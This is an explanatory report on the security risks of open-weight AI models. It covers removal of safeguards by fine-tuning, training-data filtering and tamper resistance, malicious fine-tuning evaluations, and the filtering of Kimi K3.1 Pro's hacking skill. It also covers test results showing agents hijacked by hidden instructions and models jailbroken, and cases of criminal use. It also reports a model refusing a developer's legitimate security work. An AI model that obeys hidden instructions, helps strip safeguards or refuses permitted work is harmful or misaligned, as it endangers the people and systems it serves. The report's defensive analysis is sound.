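To see what people do with altered models, 10a Labs examined 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend them. It classed 25% as openly malicious, including tools for fraud or generating malware. The other 75% could serve lawful or harmful purposes. Some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. When Anil Madhavapeddy was investigating a flaw in his own web component, Claude refused to help, but a Chinese open-weight model did the work. Models often refuse to help professional security testers too.

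According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The report's November update describes the available defences for open-weight models as "immature".

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training is easy to undo because the model still has the knowledge, so a developer can try to keep the model from learning it at all. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some using the full data and others a filtered version.

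The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the strict version, the team dropped all flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, the team used a small AI classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged and kept them for the final stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

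The team measured the result with an exam on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Each question had four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

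The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology, as an attacker might, by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models protected only by later safety training. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a harmful topic.

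Filtering failed when the attacker supplied the missing information. When the team gave filtered models exam questions together with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this. But the team defeated every defence they tested by combining fine-tuning with supplied text.

This weakness matters because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help, so the model may add little. How much it adds depends on how much skill the search requires. Human experts find better answers online than novices do, and a model that knows a subject may likewise search better than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

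The experiment is the best evidence for any defence of open weights, but it tested only small models and factual knowledge. Training stopped once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the public exam. Nobody knows whether a model a hundred times larger would need much stricter filtering, since larger models may learn more from the few documents the filter misses.

Other attempts have gone less well. OpenAI tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025, and found it ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. They conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has not produced lasting results for narrow scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as rudeness. (Casper and O'Brien led both the experiment and the review, so the review is not an independent judgement of their method.)

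O'Brien's team also trained models on false biology, reasoning that false information might be harder to correct than missing information. Adding the false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' exam scores. The team suspects that text that resembled biology helped the models guess.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also train a model so that later changes are less likely to restore a harmful ability. In one method, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack fails.

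Developers of methods to protect a model's safeguards often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kinds of models, even the best withstand only several hundred training steps. An outside attacker can vary the data, the speed of training and the type of alteration, while the developer has usually prepared for only a few combinations. Methods that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes the model less useful to honest users as well.

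A count of steps can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose 300 steps cost an attacker $3 in computer time. A defence that lasts ten times as long raises the cost to $30, which would deter hardly anyone. O'Brien's attacks on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost roughly $100 if each processor rents for $3 an hour. Suitable training data may be harder to obtain than computer time, but researchers have not established how much this slows attackers.

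Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Tamper resistance can therefore only make the safeguards harder to remove, and so far it has not made them hard enough to remove to matter.

### Testing an altered model before release

Tests of a model with its safeguards in place can badly underestimate what it will do once someone removes them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. The developer makes the dangerous version privately, measures its abilities, and decides whether to publish the original.

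In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests and deliberately fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that the altered model was not "substantially" more dangerous than other existing models, open or closed, and released gpt-oss. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have since appeared, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. OpenAI had assumed in its test that people would make such versions, so their appearance doesn't show that the test failed.

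Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI tested gpt-oss by its own rules, without outside oversight, and against a baseline that shifts as new models are released. Such a comparison can allow danger to rise gradually. If each of ten successive releases were only 5% more capable than the last, no single release would look like a large step, but the tenth would be about 63% more capable than the starting point (1.05¹⁰). OpenAI did at least run the test, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation.

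The method also has technical gaps. Researchers have mostly tested fine-tuning, although people can alter a model in other ways, such as by merging it with another model. Casper and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard set of attacks, and that results depend heavily on the attacker's settings. A developer who tries a few weak attacks could honestly report that the model resisted them. And a test before release can't cover better attacks that someone invents a year later, when the developer can no longer recall the weights.

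### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of overlapping skills

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is the clearest case so far of a developer trying to filter hacking skills out of a leading open-weight model. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice exercises. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed both for the public release and kept ordinary programming tasks.

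Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The results come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

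| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without filtering, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The filtered model still solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

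This is probably because hacking and programming require mostly the same skills. With Log4j, the programmer repairing the flaw and the attacker exploiting it both had to understand how the program handled a visitor's text. A developer can remove most documents about dangerous biological viruses from the training data and still have a model that writes good software, but a model that can't trace data through a program would be a poor programmer. Casper and colleagues had listed this overlap between attack and defence as an open question for filtering, and Moonshot's figures suggest that filtering can't easily separate the two.

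However, this case is only a partial test of filtering. O'Brien's team filtered the data from the start of training, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so whatever K3 had already learned about security was probably still in the weights. Filtering from the start might remove more of that knowledge, but would mean repeating the most expensive part of training. The comparison also covers only the two versions as Moonshot trained them. An attacker could fine-tune the released model on public security material, and the 9.5 points don't measure how long that would take or how much skill it would restore.

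Moonshot says it aims only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). Even a modest cut in the model's hacking ability could be enough to meet that standard. But the standard allows more capability whenever the best closed models improve, much like OpenAI's comparison with existing models.

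In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three simulated corporate networks. It did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced in June and made available only to selected users (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

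AISI did not have to remove any safeguards for these tests, because Moonshot's K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. A joint British and American evaluation of its predecessor, Kimi K3, published by the US standards agency NIST, found that the safeguards did not stop that model from attempting to develop exploits. The cuts to the training data were therefore K3.1 Pro's main protection against use for hacking, and an attacker could use its remaining hacking abilities without altering the model.

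### Which defences developers report using

Casper and colleagues also read the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025, one from each of ten organisations, to see which safeguards the developers mentioned:

| Defence | Developers that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing the model in altered form | 1 of 10 (OpenAI, for gpt-oss) |
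| Training the model to resist tampering | None |
| Releasing the model in stages | None |
| Marking or tracing copies of the model | None |

A developer may use a defence without mentioning it, and the survey ended in October 2025, a year before Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of the six also described only the later, smaller stages of training, where filtering probably does less to prevent tampering. Even so, a ministry choosing among these models would have found almost no evidence of how each behaves after someone alters it.

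In a staged release, the developer gives people limited access first and publishes the weights later, so that it can watch for misuse in the meantime and change its plans. Moonshot let customers use K3.1 Pro through its own service for about twelve days before publishing the weights. A period that short might reveal careless misuse, but a patient attacker would wait for the download.

Under other proposals, the developer would permanently keep some of the weights on its own server, so that the user's copy doesn't work alone. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and researchers don't yet know how hard this is for large models. Encryption could in principle let people run a model they can't read or alter, but current methods can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

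Marking a model's weights could help investigators learn which model a criminal had used, though it would not prevent the misuse. Marks on a model's output often become undetectable after ordinary changes such as compression or fine-tuning, and the people investigators most want to trace have the most reason to remove any mark.

A developer that invests in any of these defences bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to strangers whom criminals would otherwise have attacked. Casper and colleagues say that private companies have limited incentives to do this work. Unpaid maintainers of open-source components face a similar problem, but Alibaba and Google, unlike those maintainers, can afford the expense.

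### The comparison with hacking tools

Published hacking tools are the nearest parallel in ordinary software. Security testers use them to attack their employers' systems with permission, and criminals alter the same tools to attack systems without permission. CISA noted that most specialists came to accept this because the tools help defenders more than attackers.

Governments find it just as hard to separate attack from defence in AI. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. Defenders have little use for a malware generator, but they depend on tools that find vulnerabilities. Moonshot argues that its own model's open weights help defenders by letting more organisations check their software, including old programs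 that get little attention.

The comparison with hacking tools has limits, though. Most published exploits attack a particular flaw and stop working on any system whose owner installs the patch, as a Log4Shell exploit does once Log4j is repaired. A capable model can look for a different flaw, so no single patch makes it obsolete. It also supplies some of the skill a criminal would once have needed to adapt a tool to a new target.

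Defenders benefit from a published hacking tool only if they can fix the flaws it finds. A bank with paid security staff could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own code and fix the flaws within days. But the volunteer who maintains an open-source component in the bank's software may already have hundreds of unread reports, and an attacker with the same model needs only one flaw that the volunteer hasn't fixed yet.

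## How to judge the added risk of releasing or adopting an open model

Before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, it had to judge whether the release would do more harm than good, including to people who would never use the model. A hospital deciding whether to use K3.1 Pro mainly needs to know what using the model could do to its own patients and systems, because criminals can download the model whether or not the hospital does. The same test result can favour releasing a model but count against adopting it. For example, a low score for hacking makes a model safer to release, but less useful to a hospital that wants to find flaws in its own software.

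### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with existing tools. If a criminal can find instructions for an attack with a search engine, a model that repeats them adds little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to estimate this risk in six steps. Some of the 25 researchers worked for organisations that publish open models, such as Meta and EleutherAI. The table shows how they applied the steps to one threat, the use of AI to find flaws in software:

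| Step | Question | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Lone hackers, small groups or states would search for flaws automatically |
| Existing risk | What can they do without open models? | Use older flaw-finding programs and free attack toolkits |
| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Several layers of security, defenders' own scans and rewards for reporting flaws |
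| Added risk | What evidence is there that open models make things worse? | No known case of criminals finding flaws this way |
| New defences | How easily can defenders respond? | They can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of this threat to be low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made without the subject's consent. People could already make these with photo-editing software, but open image generators let people without special skills make them of a particular person, and defences were weak.

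The added risk also depends on whether the open model is compared with older tools or with a closed model. The owner of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, but Kapoor and colleagues doubted that the owner could reliably tell a criminal looking for flaws from a defender doing the same.

A model's hacking score is not enough to judge the risk it adds. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 criminal groups attack companies each year and 2% succeed, causing 20 break-ins. An open model raises the success rate to 3%, or 30 break-ins, so it seems to add 10. If defenders use the same model to prevent a quarter of these, the total falls to 22.5 and the model adds only 2.5. But if the model also makes attacks so cheap that twice as many groups try, the total rises to 45 even with those defenses, and the model adds 25. A test of hacking skill helps to estimate the change in the success rate,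 but not how many break-ins defenders will prevent or how many more groups will attack.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps of their framework and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six had not proved that open models add risk, though the risk could still exist. The framework doesn't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

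### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Defenders can use the best closed models before criminals can download anything equally capable, so it matters how long open models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag for general ability. He took an open model's score on an index of many tests and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model matched it.

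Other studies have measured the lag for hacking alone. They include *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which reports findings from the research organisation Epoch AI. The GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 models they tested come from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Measured by |
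|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 177 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months in July 2026 | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months in autumn 2026 | Barry |

K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the result depends on the measurement date. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

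The gap in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. The institute thinks its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to get their best performance. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open models also cost much less to run.

In AISI's December tests, K3.1 Pro did about as well as June's Claude Mythos 5, which suggests that the lag has stayed at roughly five months. On the easiest of the three simulated networks, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin. A difference of one attempt could easily be chance. The networks also had no human defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

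Closed models have meanwhile moved further ahead of open ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, completed the institute's hardest network in every finished run. K3.1 Pro could not complete it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

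A bank with paid security staff can use a closed model to find and fix flaws in its software in the months before then. Volunteers may need much longer, judging by the backlog of unpatched flaws found through Project Glasswing.

### Evidence of attacks that used open-weight models

Criminals have used open-weight models for some time, though mostly for tasks that did not need a very capable model. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) mentions WormGPT, a tool built on the open model GPT-J that criminals used to write malware and convincing scam emails.

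In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that attackers had emailed to government officials. Once on a computer, it used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 2.5-Coder to generate commands for collecting information and documents. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the model probably added little to the attack. LameHug reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could have blocked its access. It could not have done so if the attackers had run the model privately.

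The best evidence that newer models add risk comes from an experiment in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026). Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that were already in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. With one of these attacks, a website could copy files from the computer of anyone who opened the page.

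A criminal would still have to bring victims to the website. The experiment also doesn't show how much risk GLM-5.3 adds, because that depends on what the same attacks would cost with a closed model or a skilled person. But $1,000 is far less than a specialist would earn in the weeks the work might take, and a closed model might refuse the job. Mozilla could reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

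A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which some people called "Black October", made the question more urgent. The disclosures are weak evidence about open models in particular, because defenders also disclose vulnerabilities and may have found these with closed models.

This evidence undermines the 2024 judgement that the marginal risk was low. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Defenders still have a lead of several months, but many volunteer projects can't use it. The marginal risk is probably now substantial for software that takes months to patch, though nobody has measured it in actual break-ins.

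### Positions on release

CISA bases its case for open models on published hacking tools, which it thinks help defenders more than attackers, partly because adversaries often get such tools anyway.

That reason is weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of ability. A criminal gang can write or steal a scanning tool, but it can't train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Once one company has published such a model, a second model like it adds much less risk. In Moonshot's own hacking test, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did slightly better than K3.1 Pro, so keeping K3.1 Pro private would have done little to hinder attackers.

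Some advocates of open models think exaggerated warnings have made governments too cautious. In autumn 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had become downloadable in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had changed in the month after its release.

After Black October, Lambert (2026) wrote a follow-up, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He quoted warnings he considered exaggerated, including one from the podcast host Rob Wiblin that such a model in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word. He now expects an expensive period of repairs, and still thinks open models help to balance attack and defence.

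A month without known attacks is not strong evidence that the added risk is low, because attacks can take longer than that to prepare or detect. Equifax did not notice its intruders for more than two months, and the XZ attacker prepared for more than two years. But Lambert's argument about balance has some merit, because caution can also hurt defenders. A small company outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview to check its own code. An open model of the same ability would have been available to both that company and its attackers.

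Companies on both sides of the debate over open models have money at stake. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets the model spread through other companies' computers. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, which earns its money mainly from closed models, called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape".

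Another group would make release depend on the results of tests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, propose that a developer first create the most dangerous version of its model that an attacker could make, then compare it with existing tools and closed models. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

- Green: the remaining risk is acceptable even for altered copies, and the developer publishes the weights.
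- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages, or only to approved researchers and users, while it reduces the risk.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

They would set the limits lower than for a closed model with the same abilities, because the developer of an open model can't screen users or withdraw the model later. They also consider society's ability to cope, so whether a model is acceptable could depend on how strong defences are at the time.

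The framework recommends lighter checks for models that are much less capable than the best closed models. This saves effort, but a model's distance behind the best models is a poor guide to its danger when those models are improving quickly. A model six months behind in December 2026 can do things that no model could do in December 2025.

Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, helped write the framework, which uses that model's release as an example. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then gave other customers access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. GLM-5.3 later produced the Firefox attacks. The staged release may have given defenders useful time, but a test protects the public only if somebody sets the right limit for what is safe to release. In this case, Z.ai wanted to publish the model and also decided whether it was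 safe enough.

De Gregorio would control particular dangerous abilities and leave the rest of a model alone. This approach is attractive because it avoids restricting useful models, but Moonshot's attempt to filter out hacking skill removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain in that skill.

Nobel and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat AI systems as either "open" or "closed". They divide a system into eight parts: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model), operating controls and records, the application that people use, and the people involved. Each part can be more or less open, and each has different effects on safety, innovation, democratic control and national security. For example, a developer could publish records of how its model failed without publishing the weights. This would teach researchers something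 without giving criminals a model they could alter.

Nobel and colleagues also point out that open-source software as a whole never came close to being illegal, whereas some AI proposals would have made it impossible to publish certain models. Governments once restricted narrow kinds of software, such as strong encryption. The Pentagon commissioned a study on whether to ban open-source software from its systems, but the study, published in 2003, advised against a ban. Nobel and colleagues want to give lawmakers options that don't prevent models from being published.

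Their approach helps most with harms that the operator wants to avoid. A bank could learn much more about a model if the developer also published the training data. The approach helps less against criminals, who mainly need the weights. Lawmakers who worry about hacking still have to decide whether a developer may publish the weights.

### Government tests of Chinese models

An organisation that wants to use an open model can start with published tests. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

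- **Ability.** The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.
- **Hijacking.** AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. Hijacked agents sent scam emails, ran malware and gave away passwords, all in a simulation.
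- **Jailbreaks.** The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for the American models.
- **Propaganda.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives.

The hijacking result matters most to a hospital or bank, because an outsider could exploit it without the operator's consent. How serious a twelvefold difference is depends on the baseline rate. With a baseline of 1%, the higher rate is 12%, which good supervision might contain. With a baseline of 5%, it is 60%, which would make an agent unusable for many jobs. The jailbreak result matters more for a public chatbot than for a tool that only trusted staff use. A foreign ministry has more reason than a hospital to worry about propaganda.

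The evaluation was also part of a political contest. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered tests of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". The measurements may still be sound, but outsiders can't repeat the ones that used CAISI's private tests. Only one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight, so the results are better evidence about DeepSeek against closed American models than about open models in general. All three DeepSeek models are now more than a year old. None of the main findings concerned a hidden backdoor, which tests like these would probably miss.

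In July 2026, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability shortly before Moonshot published its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which a model must develop a complete attack from a known flaw. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

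The evaluation did not name those American models, so readers can't check whether criminals had access to any of them. Some users also suspected that a limit on the length of each attempt had lowered Kimi K3's score, because the model generates a lot of text as it works. The reassurance did not last long, since K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests less than five months later.

Private evaluators similarly found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

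Early in 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices. The best reason for these restrictions is that DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to servers in China. This reason doesn't apply to a ministry that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines, because it sends DeepSeek nothing. But the model is still vulnerable to hijacking and could still contain a backdoor.

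### What an organisation gains by running its own model

Privacy is the most obvious benefit. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to another company, and the model can work offline. The hospital can also fine-tune it on local documents or for a language that large companies neglect.

A supplier can't withdraw a model that an organisation has downloaded, but it can cut off access to one it hosts. According to Martin, the US export order of June 2026 forced Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Companies also regularly retire old models, so an organisation that has carefully tested one version then has to test another.

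An organization that wants these benefits has to secure the server, check the model's files, install fixes for the software that runs it, and watch for announcements about flaws. With a closed service, the supplier does much of this work.

### A hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft 400,000 discharge letters a year from patients' records. The choice between an open and a closed model may not depend on quality. Nobel and colleagues cite a study in which Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital. The hospital should still test both kinds of model on its own past letters.

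These invented figures show how the hospital could compare its options. A closed service charges 10 cents a letter. A downloaded model needs half of an engineer's time, at $60,000 a year, and a $300,000 server that lasts four years. A leak of patients' records would cost $5 million. The yearly chance of a leak is 1% with the closed service, 0.5% on the hospital's own server if an experienced security team looks after it, and 3% if nobody does. The closed service also has a 10% chance each year of being withdrawn by its supplier, which would cost the hospital $200,000 in disruption.

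| Expected yearly cost | Closed service | Downloaded model, with a security team | Downloaded model, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $40,000 | $135,000 | $135,000 |
| Leaks (chance × cost) | $50,000 | $25,000 | $150,000 |
| Loss of the supplier (chance × cost) | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $110,000 | $160,000 | $285,000 |

On these figures, the closed service is cheapest, and a hospital without security staff should not run its own model. But if the hospital used the model ten times as much, the closed service would cost $470,000 in total, while the downloaded model, with a second server and a security team, would cost $235,000. A law requiring patients' records to stay in the building would rule out the closed service, whatever the cost.

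Hijacking is missing from the table because the hospital can limit that risk more easily than it can estimate it. If the model only drafts letters, and a doctor reads each one before it goes out, a hidden instruction in a patient's file might spoil a letter but could not make the model send records to a stranger. If the model could search all records and send emails without review, the hospital would need much stronger evidence that it resists such instructions.

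The hospital could also pay another company to host an open-weight model. Patients' data would still leave the hospital, but it could choose a host in its own country and move the same model elsewhere if that host failed. For a hospital with these costs, the sensible choice is probably to use the closed service for now and keep a tested open model that it could switch to within days.

### Rules in the European Union and the United States

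The EU's AI Act has lighter rules for open models up to a certain size. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation but must still meet the other two duties. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

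The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of this number is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens

Training a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on 34 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ calculations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. Whether the model is open or closed, its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

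Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as free and open-source if it limits the number of users or requires a separate agreement for some commercial uses. The licences for Llama and Kimi K3 therefore probably don't qualify, even though anyone can download the models.

De Gregorio found that the Act is poorly suited to open models because many standard security measures depend on control that developers lose when they release a model. Nobel and colleagues object that both the Act and the US Action Plan equate openness with publishing the weights.

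A hospital that fine-tunes an open model does not normally take on the original developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it does so only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. A system that helps diagnose patients can count as high-risk under the AI Act whether its model is open or closed. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts products covered by the EU's medical device rules.

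US policy favours open models more explicitly. The Action Plan of July 2025 lets developers decide whether to release their models openly and promises government support for open models, partly so that other countries build on American models instead of Chinese ones. The bill that came closest to creating a legal barrier was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to keep controlling their models after release, which is impossible once the weights are published.

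The June order against Anthropic went the other way, but it applied to a closed model, so the company could still cut off access. By November, the foreign nationals the order had barred from Mythos could download a Chinese model with similar hacking ability.
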